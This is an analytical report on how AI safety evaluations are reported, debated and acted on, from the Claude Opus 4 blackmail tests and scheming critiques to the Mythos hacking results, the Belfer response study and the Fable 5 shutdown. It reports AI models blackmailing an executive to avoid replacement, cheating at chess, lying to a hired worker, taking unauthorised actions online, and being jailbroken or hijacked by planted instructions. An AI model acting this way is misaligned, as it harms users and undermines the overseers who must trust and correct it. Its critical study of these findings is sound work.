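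In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It said the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 samples, and blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those. It said it was in a test in 64.8% of the samples, and blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those. The overall rate was therefore between 16% and 30%, depending on what it did in the samples where it gave no answer. Without that instruction, the rate was at least 86%. So the 84% reported in the news was the rate for one scenario under one set of instructions, and a few extra lines could change it greatly.

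The same experiment also provides some evidence against dismissing the blackmail as play-acting. If Claude had only been playing along with an obvious fiction, it should have misbehaved more when it recognised the fiction, but it misbehaved less. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Commentators read these results in opposite ways. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) treats them as a reason to stop dismissing worries about rogue AI as science fiction. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* (Edwards, 2025) says they came from "highly contrived" tests and that the coverage presented "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". Both can be partly right, since a design flaw in a system that sends emails can hurt people whether or not the system intends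 harm.

### Lessons from a chimp

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute made the most careful version of the "contrived" complaint. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examines the evidence that AI models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend, and compares it with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

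A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and she delighted researchers and reporters by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded the exchanges between his own chimp, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. After he published, funders abandoned the field.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerated language. In their best-known anecdote, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had hired an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block bots) and had falsely claimed to be visually impaired. But a researcher had suggested the hiring site to the model and browsed the web for it.

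Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told that anecdote on American television as proof that AI can manipulate people. OpenAI's system card had not mentioned the human help. But Quanta later corrected its own article, which had misdescribed how the researchers guided the model.

Summerfield and colleagues compare an experiment with a hypothetical one to show how much a cover story affects the way people interpret a result. In the first, researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems at all costs and also to shut itself down. The model wavers, and the researchers report that it resists shutdown. In the second, they tell the model to recommend one dessert and let it learn that another is better. The model might waver in the same way, but nobody would see this as a sign of danger to humanity.

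Summerfield and colleagues also point to weak measurements, such as those in a study that found AI models cheat at chess. They accept this finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as cheating, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

A researcher who had worked on the blackmail study, and on three others that the paper cites, welcomed the paper and agreed with much of it. However, he argued that the need for controls depends on a test's purpose. Researchers need controls to measure how often a model misbehaves, he said, because they can get almost any behaviour by asking for it, but one failure is enough to show that safety training can fail. This is a good defence of the blackmail test, since Anthropic was looking for failures, but it doesn't justify journalists reporting the rate as a forecast.

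He also rightly objected to the paper's claim that Anthropic had admitted, in supplementary material, to steering the model towards blackmail. The admission is on the same page of the system card as the 84% figure, and *Agentic misalignment* describes the steering in its main text.

The two sides disagreed most about words such as "pretending" and "willing". Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose roles as a villain reveal little about the actor's own wishes. The other side replied that if a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe what the characters want, because users interact with the characters. They also argued, correctly, that such words make papers easier for laypeople to follow, but laypeople are also the readers most likely to conclude that the machine is afraid to die.

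Summerfield and colleagues expected some critics to argue that the stakes are high enough to justify accepting weak evidence. They answered that researchers should not let the importance of a result affect their assessment of it, and that poor work damages the credibility of the whole field. A government can still take precautions on weak evidence, as long as nobody calls it strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) handles this distinction well. It describes a real chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them, classes this as misaligned behaviour, and says it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow a loss of control.

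### Were the Mythos warnings marketing?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, saying that it was too good at hacking for a general release. The claim invited suspicion. In *Mythos or mirage*, a post on a security firm's blog, Jowers (2026) urged readers to "look past the marketing". But the AI Security Institute provided an outside check. It had early access to the model and, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, had been running the same hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare the results directly with those of earlier models.

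The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up" over earlier ones. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and, in 3 of 10 attempts, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which no model had done before. But the network had no active defenders or security monitoring.

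Journalists gave this evaluation opposite headlines. Computing's was *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Quinn wrote that it was too early to judge the "much-hyped" model, because the Institute could not tell whether it could attack well-defended systems. Neither misreported the evaluation. Computing described how much better Mythos was than its predecessors, while Quinn asked whether it threatened a properly defended company, which the Institute had not tested.

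The Institute tested a newer version a month later. According to the results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the newer version completed the first simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 successes on the first simulation is weak evidence by itself. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. The results on the second simulation are better evidence of progress.

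The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that the Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded the faster trend. Outside testers confirmed the jump in ability that Anthropic had warned about and found a similar jump in a competitor's model, but they did not establish that Mythos could successfully attack a well-defended company.

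According to Scientific American, the Institute reported in August 2026 that AI agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet while trying to complete a hacking challenge. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them. Because the agents acted on the real internet, critics can't dismiss the finding as a model playing a role in a fictional company. Researchers at the same institute had also written *Lessons from a Chimp*, so it is hard to accuse them of wanting to believe the finding.

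### The charge of fear-mongering

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the businesses it is supposed to control. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

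The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long statement rebutting "inaccurate claims" about its policies, and Fortune (2025) notes that he borrowed Vice President JD Vance's words to do so. AllMind's *Anthropic CEO claps back after Trump officials accuse firm of AI fear-mongering* reports that Amodei cited a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and the company's support for SB 53, a California AI safety bill.

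The defence contract suggests that Anthropic was not hostile to the administration. Its support for SB 53 proves little, since a sincere company and a scheming one might both support the bill. In the post, as Pietsch quotes it, Sacks does not dispute any particular finding. Even if Anthropic wanted regulation for selfish reasons, its models might still be dangerous, and the Mythos evaluation is better evidence of whether they are than anyone's motives. The following June, the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a safety finding. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his position by then, was still accusing the company of regulatory capture in August.

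Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and Quanta suggests they include frightening stories because these are excellent free advertising. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, which analyses 12,000 articles from 2025, gives some reason to doubt this. Anthropic got 4% of the coverage of AI companies, against OpenAI's 22%, and its emphasis on safety had not won it much more favourable coverage than its rivals got. However, Carma is a commercial media analyst, and news coverage is not the same as sales, so a frightening system card might still impress business customers.

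The Internet Governance Project (2026) makes a similar charge against academics. It argues that stories of AI bullying people keep safety research funded and in the public eye, while a finding that models are just computing infrastructure would never make a front page. This describes a real bias in what gets published, but it applies to the whole literature and can't show which findings are false. That requires rerunning the tests, and Anthropic published the code for its blackmail experiments so that others could.

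### Safety-washing and the AI Safety Index

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes the opposite accusation. It examines red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and draws on earlier research that called the practice "security theater". Developers can adjust what the testers look for, and repeating the exercise with a similar team may not find anything new. The paper argues that red teaming nevertheless helps support an image of safe and socially responsible innovation. Readers can check this criticism more easily than a bare accusation of bad faith, by finding out who the testers were and what they were allowed to try.

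In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies, and none got better than a C+. Some press coverage makes it easy to mistake the Index for an audit. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, described the previous edition as a "report card" from an "AI safety watchdog", and The Independent called it a "new study" by AI safety experts. By contrast, eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

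The warning matters because the reviewers grade companies, not models. Of the Index's 37 indicators, ten are about sharing information, and others cover governance and safety plans. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing more, including the kind of findings that led to the blackmail headlines about Anthropic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused instead on the companies' promises, reporting that four companies had weakened or dropped earlier ones.

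The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in February 2026, five months before it published the grades. An advocate can still grade fairly, but few readers of a story that calls the institute a "watchdog" would know to ask whether it did.

The letters also make small differences look large. The Index converts each company's score into a letter on the American scale, where a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B- is worth 2.7. The published letters match the scores only if the Institute always rounds down. The last column shows the letters that rounding to the nearest grade would give.

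| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Axios and eWEEK both reported three failing grades, but only Mistral would have failed if scores had not been rounded down. Rounding down is legitimate, and schools often do it. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C because its score was 0.02 points below the C+ boundary.

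The grades for "existential safety", which covers preparation for the most extreme risks, are less sensitive to this. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best grade, a D+, which covers scores from 1.3 to just under 1.7. Even generous rounding would therefore have given no company more than a C-.

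## What do companies and regulators do with adverse findings?

Press coverage of a bad test result can embarrass an AI company, but only the company can fix the model, and only a government can force it to. In November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published a study for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. They looked for public signs that anyone had acted on outside evaluations of the most advanced AI models, and found few.

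### What the researchers counted

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They split these into 1,120 distinct findings and sorted them in stages.

The study counted a finding as adverse only if it came from an actual test, concerned a model or developer that readers could identify, and pointed to something that might be a credible hazard under AI companies' own safety frameworks. These frameworks are published policies that list the dangers the companies worry about and explain how they will manage them. The standard is fair to the companies because it covers only hazards that the industry itself has named. But the frameworks mostly deal with extreme risks such as biological weapons and hacking. A test showing that a hiring tool rejects older applicants would probably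 not have counted, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary unfairness.

The researchers then selected the findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they searched for a "specific and proportionate" response from the company, meaning a particular remedy that the company had publicly described and explicitly credited to the finding. The remedy could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, for example.

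| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse | 211 |
| Significant risk | 179 |
| Significant risk, with a documented company response | 25 |
| Significant risk, with no documented company response | 154 (86.0%) |

This definition counts only a remedy as a response, so a company that merely states "we have strengthened our safeguards" or publishes a careful rebuttal has not responded. But some adverse findings are wrong. Summerfield and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt several alarming results about scheming, and a company could sensibly refuse to retrain its model over a badly controlled experiment. The right response rate is therefore below 100%, though nobody knows how far below.

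Governments did little more. The researchers documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. The June 2026 order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 was binding, but it may or may not be the case they counted. A government can cite a finding in a speech or policy paper with almost no effort or commitment, so the 39 non-binding cases are weak evidence that officials took the findings seriously.

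### Silence or inaction?

The 86% could mean that companies ignore most warnings, or that they fix most problems and don't mention it. Let *f* be the share of significant findings that companies fixed, and *d* the share of those fixes that they described in public and credited to the evaluator. The study measures only the product:

$$f \times d = \frac{25}{179} \approx 0.14$$

Companies fixed 14% of the problems if they credited every fix, 28% if they credited half, and all of them if they credited about one in seven. We can't tell from the count which of these is closest to the truth. Casper and his co-authors therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence of companies responding "attributably and verifiably".

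There are ordinary reasons to expect a low *d*. A company that credits an outsider admits that its own testers missed something, and a lawyer might advise against that. A round of retraining can fix dozens of faults at once, so no single report gets the credit. Companies also decide what to disclose. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

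But there are also reasons to expect a low *f*. Fixes take staff away from the next model, and stricter safeguards annoy customers by blocking harmless requests. A company has less reason to do either if it expects nobody to check.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, released a report on the same day as the Belfer study. The report shows how hard it is to classify a response. GAO investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. They got past each one's safeguards in under 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four companies replied in writing.

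Google said the tests involved earlier models and pointed to continuing improvements. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, described protections they had added since. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model. That model generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company checked these results.

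Google's reply would fail the Belfer test because it doesn't mention a specific fix. OpenAI's reply is harder to judge because the company tied its rerun to the GAO's requests but would presumably have released GPT-6 Astra anyway. The improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with the investigators, though that hardly matters to the public as long as the improvement is real.

The GAO case also shows that companies will answer when an official body asks. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the four products. Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots gave an attacker any advantage over an ordinary web search, and the GAO conceded that a controlled comparison would have been useful. A company that raised the same objections in a blog post would appear in the Belfer data as not having responded.

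### How to tell the difference

It is easier to find out whether a problem persists than whether the finding led to the fix. An evaluator can rerun the original test on the current version of the model, but would need fresh questions of the same kind in case the company had trained the model on the old ones. If companies had quietly fixed most of the 154 problems, a retest would show it, and the 86% would reflect how companies respond to evaluators rather than whether they fix problems.

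Evaluators need a comparison group to learn whether the report caused the fix. Suppose an evaluator finds 40 minor workarounds for a model's safeguards, reports 20 chosen at random to the company, and retests all 40 three months later. If 16 of the reported workarounds and 6 of the unreported ones have stopped working, the company would have fixed about 30% anyway, and reporting accounts for the other 50 percentage points. If 6 have stopped working in each group, the company may be improving its model but is not acting on the reports. This design is unsuitable for dangerous flaws because it deliberately withholds half of them from the company.

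A third source of evidence is the company's records, which would show when engineers opened a ticket and what they changed. Outsiders can't see these records, but an overseer could compare them with the full report that Kalkar and colleagues would give the overseer.

The 449 reports are also an incomplete record of what evaluators have found. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which examines evaluators working inside a company, warns about exit clauses. These clauses, like the right to withdraw from METR's pilot, let a developer keep adverse findings from the public. A developer could use one to hide a problem without fixing it, or to fix a problem in private, so the true response rate could be higher or lower than the rate among the 449 reports.

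Two features of the count also make the 86% figure less precise than it appears. One report can contain several findings, so a company that ignored a single document might add three or four to the total of 154. Findings published in summer 2026 had only a few months to draw a response before the study appeared. Accounting for both seems unlikely to make the figure reassuring.

### What the companies have promised

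Safety frameworks set out, in outline, what a company must do when a test goes badly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the usual pattern, in which a company names capabilities that would be dangerous, tests whether a model is approaching them, and promises stronger protection if it is. That protection includes security against theft of the model and safeguards against misuse by customers.

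Outside evaluators play a supporting role in this scheme. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a company's own evaluations and make them more robust, where appropriate. The promise therefore depends on the company judging that its model is near a threshold, and an outside finding starts the process only if the company accepts it.

The promises are worded even more loosely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

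The strongest kind of commitment on their list links two thresholds. If a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of protection must reach another, and if it can't, the company stops. For example, a company could promise, "If the model solves half of our expert virology tasks, our filters must block 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, or we will not release it." Anyone with the test results could check whether the company had kept that promise.

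Most frameworks are less definite. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds are defined by words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most companies say they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure their risk against that of their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without anybody breaking a rule. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

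Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice from its rivals on every criterion. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and it does seem harsh to grade AI companies against nuclear power, which has had decades to learn. The gap between best practice and the median is widest in governance (who decides, and who checks them), which includes steps such as appointing an internal auditor that require no scientific breakthrough. The best governance practices add up to 75%, while the median company scores 20%.

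These scores grade documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. They still affect how to read the Belfer figures, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. Many of the 154 unanswered findings may therefore not involve a broken promise.

The law may make this worse. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The virology promise above would expose a company to much more legal risk than a promise to "consider appropriate measures." If regulators punish broken promises without setting a minimum for what companies must promise, careful lawyers will keep the promises vague.

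The frameworks have changed since that study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found them fuller, but still short on numerical thresholds and independent audits. Anthropic had also retreated from its earlier commitment to pause. Revisions like Anthropic's may be justified, but outsiders cannot judge them unless companies publicly log the changes and explain them. Stelling and colleagues had already complained that companies weakened earlier commitments without doing either.

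In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR describes the pledge as voluntary and says it covers the assessment of safety practices. The pledge is worth having, but a company could keep it and still do nothing about the auditor's findings.

### How other industries get an answer

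The Belfer researchers compared organisations that evaluate AI with the established bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI lacks formal mechanisms for giving inspectors access to what they need, requiring companies to respond to findings, requiring them to fix faults, verifying the fixes, and following up until that is done. Brundage and colleagues similarly wrote in January 2026 that AI faces less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

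When the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The Board can't force the change, but the public can find out whether the government answered without searching press releases.

The second rule comes from accounting. When the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies criticises an audit firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't fixed the fault by then. If no criticism has been published after a year, readers can infer that the firm fixed whatever the inspectors found. In AI, the absence of published criticism doesn't show whether evaluators found a problem or whether the company fixed it.

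In an AI version, an evaluator would hand over its findings, wait a fixed period, test again, and publish whatever the company had left unfixed. This would suit dangerous findings especially well, because publishing a way around a safeguard before the company has fixed it helps attackers. It would need an evaluator that the company couldn't shut out afterwards, and few AI evaluators are in that position today.

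The comparison is imperfect because food inspectors have legal limits for bacteria and accountants have rules about what a firm may book as income, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about whether a result is dangerous at all. Without agreed thresholds, a duty to remedy findings would be hard to enforce, but a company could still be required to explain in writing why it rejects a finding. The GAO's exchange with the four companies suggests that this is practical. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise favours publishing recommendations together with the developer's response, and prefers detailed reports to summaries because they let readers judge whether the proposed action is enough.

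### When the government is the evaluator

In the Belfer data, governments mostly receive findings that others produce. Sometimes they produce findings themselves, and then their own interests affect how people respond to those findings.

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. CAISI is the testing centre within NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

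The largest differences were in security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow planted malicious instructions, an attack known as hijacking. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek's models and 2–3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

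MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that CAISI called its results preliminary, acknowledged known limitations in its measurements, and said it was not claiming that any model was superior "on any specific task or in general". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the same report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". He said it showed American dominance and proved that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI had tested the models of only one Chinese company and had no evidence about French or Canadian AI. Its disclaimer also ruled out much of what Lutnick concluded from the comparison it did make.

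The first people to welcome the report had already made up their minds about DeepSeek, so their reactions don't show that it persuaded anybody. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, and Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, who said the evaluation confirmed "what people have long warned".

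The most detailed attack came from Eric Hartford, who builds open models, including some without the usual safety training. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Yet he accepts most of the findings, agreeing that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, sometimes echo the Chinese government and do slightly worse on some benchmarks. He disputes the conclusion that this makes them a threat to national security, and stresses that CAISI found no spyware or hidden back doors.

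Some of Hartford's objections are good. CAISI tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias, which is unsurprising, since its instructions in the president's AI Action Plan were to look for "Chinese Communist Party talking points". Hartford also wanted comparisons with other downloadable models, such as Meta's Llama, to find out whether DeepSeek is unusually weak or typical of them. CAISI did include one, gpt-oss, but the 8% in its summary combines the American models, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek compares with other downloadable models.

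His explanation for the jailbreaks, that DeepSeek spent less on safety training, is less convincing. It may well be true, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a business whose AI agent can be hijacked into emailing its passwords to a stranger. He is right that locally run models send no data to China, but that doesn't rebut CAISI's findings, because CAISI ran the downloaded models itself and hijacking works wherever the model runs.

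The jailbreak figure probably deserves less attention than it got. CAISI wrote in a later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, that anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway. Criminals can alter such a model instead of jailbreaking it, so the 94% figure matters mainly to companies that offer DeepSeek's models to the public. The hijacking result matters to everyone who uses the models as agents.

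Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks led to a test of CAISI's good faith. Keeping benchmarks private, as SecureBio does with its tasks, prevents developers from training on them. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a public science test, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44% against 60% on a private programming test. The model was about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had fixed its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked them to get this result.

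The same report found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had reported that an American model was 35% cheaper. The GLM-5.2 assessment suggested that the model might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese models. A testing body that reported only what its minister wanted to hear would probably have left these results out. They are better evidence about CAISI than Lutnick's press statement, though they don't prove that the 2025 evaluation was fair.

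China's government does not seem to have replied directly to the 2025 evaluation. Months earlier, its foreign ministry had objected to drawing ideological lines when a reporter asked about DeepSeek (Global Times, *China opposes drawing ideological lines*, 2025). A year after the evaluation, American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, and the ministry called this "unfounded accusations and smears" (The Next Web, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Both responses dispute the accuser's motives, which can be done without test results.

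Britain instead joined in, and its AI Security Institute worked with CAISI in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest leading models at hacking. Britain's involvement makes the charge of American protectionism harder to sustain, though Beijing would not see a close US ally as neutral.

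In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued that the centre should keep publishing because its DeepSeek findings help businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, also objected, reminding the Commerce Department that CAISI was supposed to publish evaluations of Chinese models under the administration's own plan.

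Neither argument would do much to help CAISI's reputation abroad. The assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both Chinese models, came out after the reported pause. If CAISI publishes what it finds wrong with Chinese AI while the government withholds its findings about American AI, foreign readers will have a reason to discount even the accurate reports.

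## What happened when the US government acted on one finding against Claude Fable 5?

Governments seldom do more than cite an adverse finding, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department acted on one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Two days later, officials heard that Amazon researchers had found a way past one of the model's safeguards. On the evening of 12 June the department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic and the government still disagree about how serious the finding was and whether the government treated the company fairly. These are separate questions, because someone could think the finding was serious and the process unfair, or the reverse.

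### Before the release

Fable 5 was the public version of a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell without strong safeguards. Partners in Project Glasswing received its predecessor, Mythos Preview, so they could repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the project strained relations with Washington. The administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut the firm off when the government asked.

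According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls over that firm. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also been fighting the Pentagon since early in the year because it wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It also called the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never put on an American business, and Anthropic went to court.

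On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The head of the NSA would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises compulsory licensing of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the signing, when there was no published threshold for the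 model to meet and no framework for the company to join.

By then testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff among them. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch to expect narrower jailbreaks, since it doubted that anyone could prevent them all. Amazon's report was therefore consistent with the testing, and the dispute was about how severe a narrow jailbreak must be to justify taking a model off the market.

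Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release. The evidence for this comes from the company and people close to it. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway, but that does not establish whether the government approved the release.

### From phone call to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because hackers using it might threaten the financial system. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those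 of Anthropic's rivals. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of what happened that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat", without giving details.

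The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on Anthropic needed a licence to give anyone abroad or any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the less restricted version for Glasswing partners. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

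### What the government feared

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This stated reason had little to do with Amazon. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass. If so, the company spent that Friday responding to concerns about the bypass while the government was acting partly on concerns about Chinese access.

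David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who still advised the administration, gave the fullest public defence of the controls, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. In his account, a partner that both sides trusted had broken the barrier between the consumer model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he declined. Sacks denied any link with the earlier quarrels. His best point is that Anthropic had spent two months warning everyone about the abilities those safeguards blocked, so officials could hardly be blamed for taking a bypass seriously.

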